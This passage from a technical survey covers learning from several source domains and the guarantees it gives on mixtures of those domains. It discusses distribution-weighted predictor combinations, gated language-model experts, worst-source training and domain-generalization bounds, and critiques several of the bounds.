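min over z of max_i [ R_i(h_z) − Σ_j z_j R_j(h_z) ].

This gap can't be negative, because the largest of several numbers is at least their weighted average. The fixed-point theorem implies that some z brings the gap arbitrarily close to zero, so the optimal value is known in advance, which is rare in non-convex optimisation. An algorithm may still get stuck at weights that are only locally optimal, but this is easy to check, because a solution with a gap near zero is globally optimal.

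The loss is also bounded when the algorithm stops before reaching an exact solution. The theorem's proof shows that the weighted average is at most ε + ηM for every z, so if the algorithm stops at a gap of G, the loss on every mixture is at most ε + ηM + G.

To reduce the gap, Hoffman and colleagues write it as a difference of two convex functions of z. The rule is a ratio h_z = J_z / K_z, where K_z is the smoothed total density and J_z is the same sum with each term multiplied by its predictor's output. Both are linear in z apart from a constant. Under the cross-entropy loss, the excess for source i is u_i(z) − v_i(z), with

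u_i(z) = −Σ [D_i + ηU] log J_z

v_i(z) = Σ K_z log(K_z / J_z) − Σ [D_i + ηU] log K_z,

where the sums run over pairs (x, y). Both functions are convex because −log is convex and so is the relative entropy. For the squared loss, they add a multiple of −log K_z to both parts. The addition cancels in the difference, but it curves enough to make each part convex.

The algorithm starts from any weights, such as equal ones. At each step it replaces every v_i with its tangent at the current weights. A convex function lies above its tangents, so this overestimates u_i − v_i except at the current weights, where it is exact. The overestimate is convex, so standard software can find the weights that minimise its maximum over the sources. At these new weights the true gap is no larger than the overestimate, which is no larger than the old gap. The gap therefore never rises, and the weights converge to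 a local minimum. Hoffman and colleagues don't prove that this minimum is global, but on artificial data with known densities, the gap approached zero from every starting point they tried.

Computing the gap requires the loss on each source, and therefore labels. Hoffman and colleagues used a few labelled examples per source in their image experiments and none in their review experiments. For the reviews, they drew 10,000 sentences from a language model of each product category and labelled each sentence with the prediction of that category's predictor, averaging the predictions if a sentence appeared in several samples. This amounts to choosing a labelling that roughly agrees with all the source predictors.

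### Digits, office objects and reviews

The digit experiment has three sources: SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs, and MNIST and USPS, which contain handwritten digits. Hoffman and colleagues trained one network on each. They estimated each source's density from the network's internal features with Gaussian kernels. They then used 200 labelled images per source to find z, which took seconds on a single processor. Finally, they measured accuracy on seven test sets: each source alone, each pair pooled, and all three pooled.

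| Accuracy (%) | SVHN | MNIST | USPS | Mean of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN network alone | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 78.8 |
| Uniform average of the three networks | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 84.0 |
| One network trained on all the data | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Distribution-weighted, density estimates | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Distribution-weighted, source classifier | 92.3 | 99.2 | 96.6 | 95.4 |

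With density estimates, the rule beats uniform averaging by more than ten points. It matches joint training, which needs all the labelled images in one place.

The results on the pooled test sets can be calculated from the three single-source columns. Once z is chosen, the rule is a fixed predictor, so its accuracy on a mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies on the sources. SVHN supplies 26,032 of the 38,039 test images, MNIST 10,000 and USPS 2,007. Weighting the rule's accuracies of 91.4%, 98.8% and 95.6% by these counts gives 93.6%, which matches what Hoffman and colleagues measured on the full pool. Its accuracy on any other mixture of the three falls between 91.4% and 98.8%. The worst-source figures are therefore more informative than the means: 91.4% for the rule, 90.9% for joint training and 75.7% for uniform averaging. The experiment provides no evidence about a fourth collection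 of digits that is not a mixture of these three.

The second image task uses photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product pictures, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The distribution-weighted rule averages 84.7% accuracy, against 83.6% for joint training and 81.6% for uniform averaging. Uniform averaging trails by much less than it did on digits, probably because the webcam and SLR pictures are nearly interchangeable. The network trained on webcam pictures is 91.7% accurate on SLR pictures, slightly better than on its own source. Every combined method does worst on the Amazon pictures, where the rule reaches 75.2%, joint training 72.1% and uniform averaging 69.7%.

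For reviews, the sources are the four Amazon categories from the 2008 paper. On an even mixture of all four, the rule predicts ratings with a mean squared error of 1.61, or about 1.3 stars in root-mean-square terms, compared with 1.74 for uniform averaging and 1.91 for the best single predictor. Kernel mean matching has an error of 1.82, even though it uses unlabelled reviews from the target and trains a new predictor for every target.

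Mansour and colleagues tested distribution-weighted combinations on mixtures of these categories in 2008, setting z to the target's true mixture weights. That experiment tests the theorem, but the true weights are unknown in practice, so Hoffman and colleagues leave this variant out of their comparison. They do include a fixed-weight average that uses the true weights, and their rule, which doesn't use those weights, outperforms it on mixtures of two categories.

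### Predicting the source instead of estimating densities

Density estimation is the weakest step in this procedure. Cortes and colleagues avoid it by using their source classifier instead. If the classifier's probabilities are exact, it yields the same rules as exact densities would.

A trained classifier will be somewhat wrong, and Cortes and colleagues show that its errors are equivalent to errors in density estimates. Let Q̂(i | x) be the classifier's probability that x came from source i, Q̂(i) its average over inputs from all the sources, and D̄(x) the average of the source densities. The classifier then implies the density

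D̂_i(x) = Q̂(i | x) D̄(x) / Q̂(i)

for source i. The density-based rule with these estimates and weights z equals the classifier-based rule with weights proportional to z_i / Q̂(i). Existing guarantees for estimated densities therefore carry over. If the classifier favours one source across the board, the rescaled weights correct for it. The weights again come from a difference-of-convex algorithm, with a new decomposition.

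One advantage of using a classifier is that telling sources apart can be much easier than estimating their densities. Cortes and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which the first source has a broad hump far to the left and a narrow peak at zero, while the second has narrow peaks at zero and further right. Near zero, the first source is more probable. A kernel density estimate uses one bandwidth for the whole source, and a bandwidth that suits the broad hump flattens the narrow peak. With 1,000 samples, the estimates put the two sources in the wrong order near zero, where the rule depends on that order to choose between the predictors. The classifier only had to learn a threshold at about 0.3, and the resulting rule was almost 100% accurate.

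The classifier's other advantage is that it learns from the pooled inputs. In its bound, the estimation error shrinks with the total number of inputs m, whereas for kernel density estimation it shrinks only with m/k, the number per source. Apart from the factors for estimation error, the bound is kε for the classifier and ε^(1/4) M^(3/4) for kernel density estimation. With three sources, ε = 0.01 and M = 1, these are 0.03 and about 0.32. The comparison favours the classifier, but neither bound explains why the optimised weights work well. Equal weights, which need no optimisation, also guarantee kε when the densities are exact.

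On digits, the classifier-based rule averages 95.4%. On each of the three sources, its accuracy is exactly that of the network trained on that source. The classifier apparently recognises where nearly every image came from, so the rule in effect selects that source's network. Street photographs and scanned handwriting are easy to tell apart, and sources that overlap more would be a harder test. The comparison with the earlier 94.7% is uneven because Cortes and colleagues took that figure from the 2018 paper, which used 200 labelled images per source to find z, while they used 1,000. They also ran both methods with equal numbers of samples, and the classifier-based one was still more accurate.

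Their experiment on reviews is less favourable to the density-based rule than the original one. On the even mixture of four categories, with kernel density estimates in place of language models, the density-based rule and uniform averaging both have an error of 1.65, while the classifier-based rule has 1.59. Uniform averaging had an error of 1.74 in 2018, although both papers describe the same training procedure for the source predictors. The theory concerns the worst-source error, which is 1.76 for the classifier-based rule, 1.79 for uniform averaging and 1.88 for the density-based rule. With standard deviations of around 0.1 over ten random splits, the first two are hard to distinguish. The evidence that distribution weighting beats a plain average is therefore much weaker for reviews than for digits.

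Cortes and colleagues also tested both rules on census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and the sources are people with and without doctorates. With 400 samples from each source, the classifier-based rule was 80.5% accurate for people without doctorates, compared with 76.4% for the density-based rule. Both were about 70% accurate for people with doctorates.

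### Combining language models

The 2026 modular framework of Cortes and colleagues applies input-dependent weights to language models. It starts from k models, called experts, each trained on one source and then frozen. A small network, the gate, reads a whole sequence x and outputs weights g(x, i) that sum to one over the experts. The combined model gives the sequence the probability

π_g(x) = Σ_i g(x, i) π_i(x).

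Developers could then replace one expert without retraining the others, and owners of private or paywalled text could train an expert on it without handing the text over.

Cortes and colleagues describe the choice of gate as a game. The designer picks a gate for which the combined probabilities sum to one, an adversary picks a mixture of the sources, and the designer pays the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the combined model from that mixture. The divergence is convex in the mixture weights, so a single source is always among the adversary's best choices. The game therefore keeps its value if the designer instead pays Σ_i λ_i KL(D_i ‖ π_g), the average divergence over the sources. This version is linear in λ, which is what makes the fixed-point argument for a robust gate work. For any model π, the two payoffs are related by

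Σ_i λ_i KL(D_i ‖ π) = KL(D_λ ‖ π) + JSD_λ.

Here D_λ is the mixture, and JSD_λ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average divergence of the sources from D_λ. JSD_λ is zero when the sources are identical and reaches its maximum, the entropy H(λ) = −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i, when they are disjoint.

Their theorem's bound for the robust gate g* is, for every mixture,

KL(D_λ ‖ π_g*) ≤ log Σ_i exp(ε_i) − H_overlap − JSD_λ,

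where ε_i is the divergence of expert i from its own source and H_overlap measures how uncertain it is which expert a text belongs to. For three perfect experts on disjoint data, the first term is log 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and the overlap term is zero. The bound is then 0 for an even mixture, 0.09 for weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and 1.10 for a single source.

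Log 3 is also the lower bound for static gates, which use the same weights for every text. When the sources are disjoint, no gate can go below this bound, although Cortes and colleagues present the input-dependent gate as a way to do so. Their proof bounds the robust gate's loss by the loss of one particular static gate.

They also argue that diverse sources hurt a single model trained on all the data but help a gated one, because JSD_λ is a lower limit on the single model's average divergence over the sources but lowers the bound for the gated model. This compares an average divergence for one model with a bound for the other. The identity above holds for every probability distribution, so the gated model's average divergence over the sources has the same lower limit. Any advantage of gating must come from how well real networks fit mixed data, which only experiments can settle.

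The theorem covers only the training texts. A further result bounds the extra loss on new texts in terms of the complexity of the gate, which is tiny compared with the experts. But the bound multiplies this complexity by a constant at least as large as the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely sequences. For sequences of a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), that ratio is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

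### Training the gate and generating text

The training algorithm repeats three updates in turn. The first, made by the adversary, multiplies each source's weight by an exponential function of the gate's current loss on that source, so that difficult sources count for more. The second estimates the combined model's total probability from the current batch and raises a penalty when the total exceeds 1. The third is a gradient step on the gate to reduce the weighted loss plus the penalty. If the problem were convex in the gate's parameters, the average of the iterates would approach the optimal gate at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The problem isn't convex for a neural network, so Cortes and colleagues rely on the stable behaviour they observed.

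The algorithm also departs from the theory in that the adversary responds to each source's log loss instead of the divergence. Cortes and colleagues point out that the two objectives differ because some text is hard for any model to predict. The adversary can therefore concentrate on the least predictable source even when the gate's divergence is larger on another source.

The combined model can't generate text one token at a time because the gate's weights depend on the complete sequence. One exact method is to pick an expert at random, generate a sequence with it, and accept the sequence with a probability that depends on the gate. With k experts, this takes k attempts on average, so with 100 experts it discards 99% of the text. Cortes and colleagues instead use accepted sequences to train a router, a small network that sets the experts' weights for the next token from the preceding tokens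 alone. The model still uses the experts, and training the router takes little compute because their predictions are stored.

Cortes and colleagues state that an ideal router would reproduce the gated model exactly. This is true for a static gate but not in general. Suppose a text is a single token from a vocabulary of four, and the experts' probabilities are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4). A gate can select an expert separately for each token and produce (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1), which sums to one. A router must set its weights without access to the token, so it always gives the first two tokens equal probability. On a synthetic task, the trained router performed almost as well as the gate, but they report no router results on real text.

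In that task, each sequence of ten numbers either counts up or counts down. The gated model had a lower loss on every test mixture than models trained on an even mixture of the two rules. When the test mixture was fairly even, it also had a lower loss than larger models trained on that exact mixture. In principle, one model could follow both rules, since the first two numbers show the direction. The result therefore reflects the limits of very small one-layer networks more than a conflict between the sources.

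### Wikipedia, code and web text

The main experiment uses Wikipedia articles, source code and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Cortes and colleagues trained one expert per source, each with 6.5 million parameters, on 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens, plus a gate with 290,000 parameters. They compared this gated model with two models of the same total size trained on all three sources: an ordinary transformer and a standard mixture of experts, whose experts and routing are trained together. On an even mixture of held-out text, the gated model's loss was 4.994 nats per token, against 5.133 for the ordinary model and 5.080 for the mixture of experts. The gated model assigned the correct next token about 15% more probability than the ordinary model did, on (geometric) average. Over five training runs on the same data, the standard deviations were about 0.01. With different data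 splits, they rose to between 0.14 and 0.27, though the order of the three models stayed the same.

The gate can explain very little of this lead. On any sequence, the gated probability is at most the highest of the three experts' probabilities, which is at most three times their plain average. Replacing the gate with that average would therefore raise the loss by at most log 3 per sequence, or 0.009 per token. The plain average would have scored about 5.00 or better, still well ahead of both competitors. By the same calculation, errors in enforcing the total probability can't account for the lead. The improvement comes almost entirely from training the experts separately and combining their probabilities for whole sequences.

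Cortes and colleagues repeated the comparison with experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each and an ordinary model of 4.9 billion. The gated model's loss was 4.734 and the ordinary model's was 4.829, so the gated model's advantage shrank from 0.139 to 0.095. A loss of 4.83 nats corresponds to choosing among about 125 equally likely tokens, which is poor for a model of this size. Both systems were probably far from fully trained, and the advantage might disappear with longer training.

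They also varied the small-scale test set, giving the three sources weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in every possible order. The gated model had a lower loss than the ordinary one each time, by 0.10 to 0.18. A fixed model's loss is linear in the mixture weights, so the six losses should average to the loss on the even mixture. They average 5.09 for the gated model, which measured 4.994 on the even mixture, and 5.23 for the ordinary model, which measured 5.133. Since both averages are about 0.10 too high, the test samples probably differed in difficulty, which makes comparisons within a test set more reliable than comparisons between test sets. No source had a weight below 1/6, so these tests leave out the single-source targets for which the theorem's bound is weakest. They also contain no text from a fourth source, such as legal contracts or chat logs.

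## One predictor for every mixture of the training domains

A learner with labelled data from every source doesn't need to combine separate predictors. It can train a single predictor h on all the data. By the mixture identity, h does no worse on any mixture than on its worst source, which is itself a mixture with all the weight on one source. Therefore

max_λ R_λ(h) = max_i R_i(h).

The hull contains infinitely many possible targets, but the k source risks are enough to find the worst one. The natural objective is therefore to train h to minimize its largest source risk. Researchers study this objective under several names, including group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), multi-distribution learning and, when the domains are groups of people, min-max fairness.

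### Training for the worst source

In federated learning, a central model learns from data that stay on many phones or other devices. The usual procedure minimises the average loss over all the training examples. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, point out that this objective is right only if the target mixes the sources in the same proportions as the training data. That is doubtful for phones, because which phones contribute data can depend on which are charging and online.

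Collecting more data does not solve the problem. In their example, both sources always produce the same input. The first always labels it 1, and the second labels it 0 or 1 equally often. With equal amounts of data from each, pooled training gives label 1 a probability of 3/4. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.29 on the first source and 0.84 on the second, however many examples there are. The predictor that minimizes the larger of the two losses gives each label a probability of 1/2, with a loss of 0.69 on both sources. This lowers the worst loss by 0.14 but more than doubles the loss on the first source.

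The two sources conflict here because they label the same input differently. When all sources have the same label probabilities for each input, predicting those probabilities minimises the cross-entropy loss on every source. If the model class contains this predictor and data are unlimited, pooled training also achieves the lowest possible worst-source risk. With shared labelling, training for the worst source therefore matters only when the model is too simple to fit all the sources or when some source has little data.

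The algorithm of Mohri and colleagues alternates between two updates. The first changes the predictor to reduce the weighted loss Σ_i λ_i R_i(h), measured on the training data. The second increases the weights of sources with high loss and projects the result back onto the permitted weights. For convex losses, the average of the iterates approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The table compares this method with pooled training on the census income task described earlier and on next-word prediction. Perplexity, the measure used for next-word prediction, is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

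| Source | Pooled training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Census, people with doctorates (accuracy) | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| Census, people without doctorates (accuracy) | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Documents (perplexity) | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Conversations (perplexity) | 62.5 | 78.5 |

The mixture identity implies that worst-case training is more accurate than pooled training on the census task only once just over half the people in the target have doctorates. In the training data, 1.3% do. For the language model, the identity applies to the logarithm of the perplexity, and worst-case training is better only once documents make up about two-thirds of the text.

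An engineer who can rule out such extreme targets can restrict the weights. Mohri and colleagues allow any set Λ of permitted weights λ and minimise the largest risk over the corresponding mixtures. Because risk is linear in λ, also permitting every weighted average of the weights in Λ doesn't change the largest risk.

Restricting the weights also makes the guarantee tighter. The sampling error in their bound contains a factor √(Σ_i λ_i²/m_i), where m_i is the number of examples from source i. Estimating the risk on a mixture is therefore about as hard as estimating an average from 1/Σ_i(λ_i²/m_i) examples, which is the effective sample size. The census data include 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. The effective sample size can be as low as 413 if the target could consist entirely of people with doctorates, but it is at least about 20,000 if they make up at most 10% of the target.

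When the mixture weights are unrestricted, the domain with the fewest examples determines how tight the bound is. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that this makes the bound loose when every phone is its own domain, since a phone typically has only a few hundred examples. Mohri and colleagues suggest using clusters of devices as domains instead.

### How many labelled examples this takes

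The learner needs fewer examples if it can choose which source to sample next. Suppose the goal is a worst-source risk within τ of the best that a class H of binary classifiers can achieve. Let d be the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Learning from one distribution takes on the order of d/τ² examples, so drawing that many from each of k sources takes on the order of dk/τ² examples in total.

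In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) proved that (d + k)/τ² examples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. With d = 1,000 and ten sources, the number of examples is proportional to 1,010 instead of 10,000. Each additional source then adds about as many examples as it takes to measure the risk of a fixed predictor, which is fewer than it takes to learn a new one.

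Algorithms for this problem also treat it as a game. In each round, the learner trains a predictor on the current mixture, measures its loss on every source, and increases the weights of the sources where the loss is high. Drawing new training examples in every round requires many examples in total. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) gives an algorithm of this kind that needs about d/τ⁴ + k/τ² examples. For τ = 0.05, the first term is 400 times d/τ². Zhang and colleagues need fewer examples because they reuse them across rounds. At about the same time, *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same sample size, but its algorithm takes exponential time.

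The final predictor in these results is randomised and draws one of the predictors from the different rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that some problems again require on the order of dk/τ² examples if the learner must return a single member of H. For a convex loss, averaging the predictions avoids the randomness, but the average is usually not a member of H.

These sample sizes assume that the learner can get more labels from whichever source needs them, which a shop with a fixed set of 2,000 reviews per category can't do. The tolerance τ is also relative to the lowest worst-source risk of any predictor in H, which may be high.

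### A bound with distances between domains

Worst-source risk alone gives no guarantee outside the hull. Albuquerque and colleagues add terms for the distance between domains, which they measure with the H-divergence:

d_H(D, D′) = 2 sup_{η∈H} |Pr_D[η(x) = 1] − Pr_D′[η(x) = 1]|.

Here η is a classifier that tries to tell the two domains apart. If the best classifier in the class is right with probability p on an even mixture of the two domains, the divergence is 2(2p − 1). It is 0 if no classifier in the class beats guessing and 2 if one is always right. Training such a classifier on unlabelled inputs from both domains gives an estimate of the divergence.

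The divergence between two domains depends on the class H. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the divergence is zero for every pair of domains if H contains only constant functions, and zero only for identical distributions if H contains all functions.

For the absolute loss and labels between 0 and 1, Albuquerque and colleagues state the bound

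R_T(h) ≤ Σ_i π_i R_i(h) + γ + ε + min{E_D̄ |f_π − f_T|, E_T |f_π − f_T|}.

The first term is the average of the source risks, weighted by π, the weights of the mixture D̄ whose inputs are closest to the target's. The second term, γ, is the distance from the target to that mixture. The third term, ε, is the largest divergence between any two sources. (In the theorems about combining predictors, ε was the loss of the source predictors.) The last term is the label mismatch, the average difference between the target's labels f_T and the mixed labelling f_π = Σ_i π_i f_i, which is zero under shared labelling.

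The divergences use a class H̃ derived from H. Each classifier in H̃ is defined by two predictors in H and a threshold t, and marks the inputs on which the predictors differ by more than t. This connects the divergences to the risk, which is an average difference between two functions.

The term ε comes from a lemma that no two mixtures of the sources are further apart than the two most distant sources. Let D′ have weights λ_i and D″ have weights μ_j. For any classifier η, write p_i for the probability that η(x) = 1 on source i. Because both sets of weights sum to one,

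Σ_i λ_i p_i − Σ_j μ_j p_j = Σ_i Σ_j λ_i μ_j (p_i − p_j).

The absolute value of the right side is at most the weighted average of |p_i − p_j|. Each of these differences is at most ε/2 by the definition of ε. Doubling and taking the supremum over η gives d_H(D′, D″) ≤ ε.

### Making the sources indistinguishable

Source data determine the source risks and ε, but not γ or the label mismatch. Albuquerque and colleagues therefore train a network to reduce the first two. An encoder turns each input into features, and a classifier predicts the label from them. For each source, a discriminator is trained to distinguish that source's features from those of all the others. This takes k discriminators, one per source instead of one per pair of sources.

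Training alternates between the discriminators, which learn to identify the sources, and the encoder, which learns features that help the classifier and mislead the discriminators. If the discriminators can do no better than chance, the estimated ε is zero. Because this kind of training is unstable, Albuquerque and colleagues also pass the features through a random projection before each discriminator receives them.

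They tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They held out each style in turn and measured an average accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 71.6% for pooled training. These figures are inflated because they used the held-out style to choose which version of the model to keep. When they chose by accuracy on source data instead, the average fell to 65.6%.

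The method also raised accuracy on recordings of brain activity, where each person is a domain and the task is to recognise which of three emotional states the person is in. Accuracy on a new person rose from 52.0% to 55.8%, with models selected using only source data.

### The pairwise term under shared labelling

If the target is a mixture of the sources and they share a labelling, the bound becomes

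R_T(h) ≤ Σ_i π_i R_i(h) + ε.

By the mixture identity, however, the left side equals the sum on the right, so ε is unnecessary, and it can be large. In the running example, the classifier that assigns a to D1 and b to D2 is right 90% of the time, which gives a divergence of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The distribution-weighted rule with equal weights has a risk of 0.1 on both sources and therefore on every mixture. Its bound is 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7, although the absolute loss cannot exceed 1.

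Part of this excess comes from the factor of 2 in the divergence. Albuquerque and colleagues build on a single-source bound by Zhao and colleagues, who define the divergence without that factor. Without the factor, ε would be 0.8 and the bound 0.9, still nine times the true risk.

The term is unnecessary outside the hull as well. The proof in the paper's supplement begins by applying the single-source bound to D̄, the nearest mixture, as if it were one source. Under shared labelling this gives

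R_T(h) ≤ R_D̄(h) + γ = Σ_i π_i R_i(h) + γ,

where the equality is the mixture identity. The proof could stop there. Instead, it replaces the distance from the target to D̄ with the average distance from the target to the individual sources. The triangle inequality and the lemma then bound this average by γ + ε.

Because the definition includes a factor of 2, the bound still holds with γ/2 in place of γ. The expected value of |h − f| is the average, over thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the probability that |h − f| exceeds t. Each of these probabilities differs between D̄ and the target by at most γ/2, so the risks also differ by at most γ/2.

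The running example shows that this version of the bound can be exact. The target that always produces b lies outside the hull, and its nearest mixture is D2, which produces b with probability 0.9, so γ = 0.2. The predictor h1, which always answers 1, has a risk of 0.9 on D2, so the bound is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, which is its true risk on the target. The original bound gives 0.9 + 0.2 + 1.6 = 2.7.

The argument requires the labelling function f to belong to H, a condition that the theorem of Zhao and colleagues does not list. Suppose H contains only h2, which always outputs 0. Then no two members of H disagree, and every divergence is zero. If the source always produces b and the target always produces a, h2 has risk 0 on the source and 1 on the target, but the theorem's upper bound is 0. The bound for several sources requires the same condition.

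Mohri and colleagues had published a bound without a pairwise term earlier in 2019. It is the sum of the worst-source risk, the distance from the target to the nearest permitted mixture multiplied by the largest possible loss, and terms for sampling error. The distance is Σ |D_T(x, y) − D_λ(x, y)|, summed over all pairs of inputs and labels, so it includes differences in labelling and doesn't depend on H. But it is hard to estimate when there are many possible inputs, whereas the H-divergence can be estimated from a moderate sample if H has a small VC dimension.

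### When the sources label inputs differently

ε is most clearly needed when the sources have different labellings. Suppose D1 always produces a and D2 always produces b, and let f1 label every input 1 and f2 label every input 0. A predictor that predicts 1 on a and 0 on b has zero risk on both sources. Now take a target that produces a and b equally often and labels both ½. The mixed labelling f_π is also ½ everywhere, so the label mismatch is zero. The source risks and γ are zero too, but the predictor's risk on the target is ½, so the inequality would be false without ε.

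This happens because f_π averages the labellings with the same weights π_i at every input. It uses the value of f1 at b, although the first source never produces b. In the actual mixture of the two sources, a always has label 1 and b always has label 0. The labelling of a mixture is

f_D̄(x) = Σ_i π_i D_i(x) f_i(x) / D̄(x),

which weights each source by its density at x, as the distribution-weighted rule does. By convexity, the risk of h relative to this labelling is at most Σ_i π_i R_i(h). Replacing f_π with f_D̄ therefore removes ε here too, provided that f_D̄ is in H. In the example, the label mismatch becomes ½, which is exactly the predictor's risk. Under shared labelling the two definitions agree, so this defence does not apply to the simplified bound for targets in the hull.

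Reducing ε may also reduce γ, because an encoder that removes differences between the sources may remove similar differences between the sources and an unseen domain. Albuquerque and colleagues tested this on PACS by training classifiers to tell domains apart using the encoder's features. In most cases, the held-out style was harder to distinguish from the sources with their method than with pooled training. This supports the method, but the evidence covers only the four PACS styles, and the bound does not imply that reducing ε reduces γ.

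Reducing ε can also do harm. In the running example, an encoder that keeps a and b apart allows a perfect predictor, but ε is 1.6. Merging them reduces ε to zero, but every predictor then has a risk of ½ on the even mixture. Minimising the bound therefore favours the encoder that discards all the information. The actual algorithm is less extreme because it balances the two objectives, with a weight of 0.8 on classification in the image experiments.

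The same conflict arises whenever label frequencies differ between sources. If 80% of book reviews and 50% of kitchen reviews are positive, a predictor that uses features indistinguishable between the two sources makes the same average prediction for both, so its two risks add up to at least 0.3. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind, which also covers features that are only partly aligned.

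The damage shows up in the source risks when both domains have labelled data, but it can go undetected when one of them is the target. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −½, while target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 is perfect on both. An encoder that shifts both intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the input distributions identical but the labels opposite. This reduces γ to zero but raises the label mismatch to 1, so every classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 1.

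*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes this danger as an unobservable error that the representation introduces. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives a case where aligning the domains does worse than random guessing, although ordinary training on the source would have worked. Both papers discuss adaptation, where the learner even has unlabelled target inputs.

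### Mixtures of inputs and mixtures of labelled examples

The mixture D̄ in the bound combines only the input distributions, so a target can have γ = 0 and still lie outside the hull of the labelled training domains. For example, a target could produce a and b equally often, like the even mixture in the running example, but with the labels reversed, so that a is labelled 0 and b is labelled 1. A predictor that is perfect on both sources is always wrong on this target, and the label mismatch is 1. No comparison of inputs can reveal this, because the target has the same input distribution as the even mixture.

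The mixture identity applies only if the target domain's distribution of labelled examples is a mixture of the training domains' distributions. If the inputs are a mixture, the labelled examples are guaranteed to be one only when all the domains label inputs in the same way. Colored MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, was designed to violate that assumption. Its images are red or blue, and the colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first domain, 90% in the second and 10% in the third. A predictor that uses only colour has a risk of 0.2 on the first domain and 0.1 on the second, so its risk on any mixture of the two is at most 0.2, but its risk on the third domain is 0.9.

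Even when labels are shared, γ can't be measured without data from the target. Its definition includes the target's input distribution, as do the weights π of the nearest mixture. Before the shop has any travel reviews, the most it can conclude under shared labelling is

R_T(h) ≤ max_i R_i(h) + γ/2,

with an unknown second term. Once unlabelled travel reviews arrive, it can estimate γ by searching for the mixture of existing categories that a classifier finds hardest to tell apart from them. Checking the label mismatch takes labelled travel reviews as well.

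Until then, the shop can hold out one existing category at a time and measure its distance from mixtures of the other three. It would be encouraging if kitchen reviews were close to mixtures of book, DVD and electronics reviews, but that wouldn't bound the distance for travel reviews, because the shop didn't choose its four categories to represent all other categories.

### Later versions of the bound

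Later work has changed how the bound measures distance and labelling error, and some versions keep the pairwise term. *MADG* (Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the H-divergence with a divergence based on margins. The margin is half the difference between the score of the correct label and the highest score of any other label. The margin loss also penalises correct predictions with a small margin. The bound adds γ, ε and the smallest combined loss that any one predictor could achieve on the domains. A target in the joint hull needs none of these additions, because the error rate never exceeds the margin loss, and the margin loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the source losses.

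Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, derive a bound with no pairwise term. They reweight the source errors by the ratio of target to source density and add the difference between each source's labelling and the target's. They describe the result as tighter than the bound of Albuquerque and colleagues, but their proof of this covers only one source, and part of it treats the density ratio as a constant that can be ignored. That removes the effect of a change in inputs, which the distance term was meant to capture.

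Two versions from 2026 address domains in which some labels are much rarer than others. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, keep two pairwise terms, one for inputs and one for labels given the input. They add a term for predictions with small margins and use the bound to motivate a method that separates classes more widely. Their bound compares the target's label probabilities with Σ_i π_i D_i(y | x), again using the same weights at every input. In the actual mixture, the weights depend on each source's density at that input, so this term can be positive even when the target is exactly a mixture of the sources.

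Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, prove a bound without a pairwise term:

R_T(h) ≤ Σ_i π_i R_i(h) + L · W_1(D_T, Σ_i π_i D_i).

W_1 is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change with the features. The inequality holds for all weights π, so one can choose the weights that give the tightest bound. As with γ, computing the distance requires data from the target.

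Yeom and colleagues also split the difference between a held-out source and the others into two parts. The first measures changes in how common each label is, multiplied by the risk on that label. The second is a Wasserstein distance that measures changes in the features of examples with the same label. To justify their training method, they bound the second part by the sum of an alignment loss, the spread of the source features and the diameter of the feature space. But a Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the diameter, because no probability has to move further than that. The bound therefore holds whatever the alignment loss is, and gives no reason to reduce it.

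## Targets outside the convex hull but within the training support

A target can lie outside the convex hull of the sources even when every input it produces could also come from a source. For such a target, the bound based on γ, the distance to the nearest mixture of sources, still includes a γ/2 term. This is too pessimistic for a predictor that makes no mistakes on the sources, because under shared labelling it makes none on the target either. A bound that multiplies the source risk by a finite factor avoids this problem, since it is zero whenever the source risk is zero.

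### Density ratios

Suppose some mixture D_λ of the sources satisfies D_T(x) ≤ C · D_λ(x) at every input x. Under shared labelling, any fixed predictor h then satisfies

R_T(h) = Σ_x D_T(x) L(h(x), f(x)) ≤ C Σ_x D_λ(x) L(h(x), f(x)) = C · R_λ(h).

If h has risk at most ε on every source, its risk on the target is at most Cε. For a target in the hull, C is 1.

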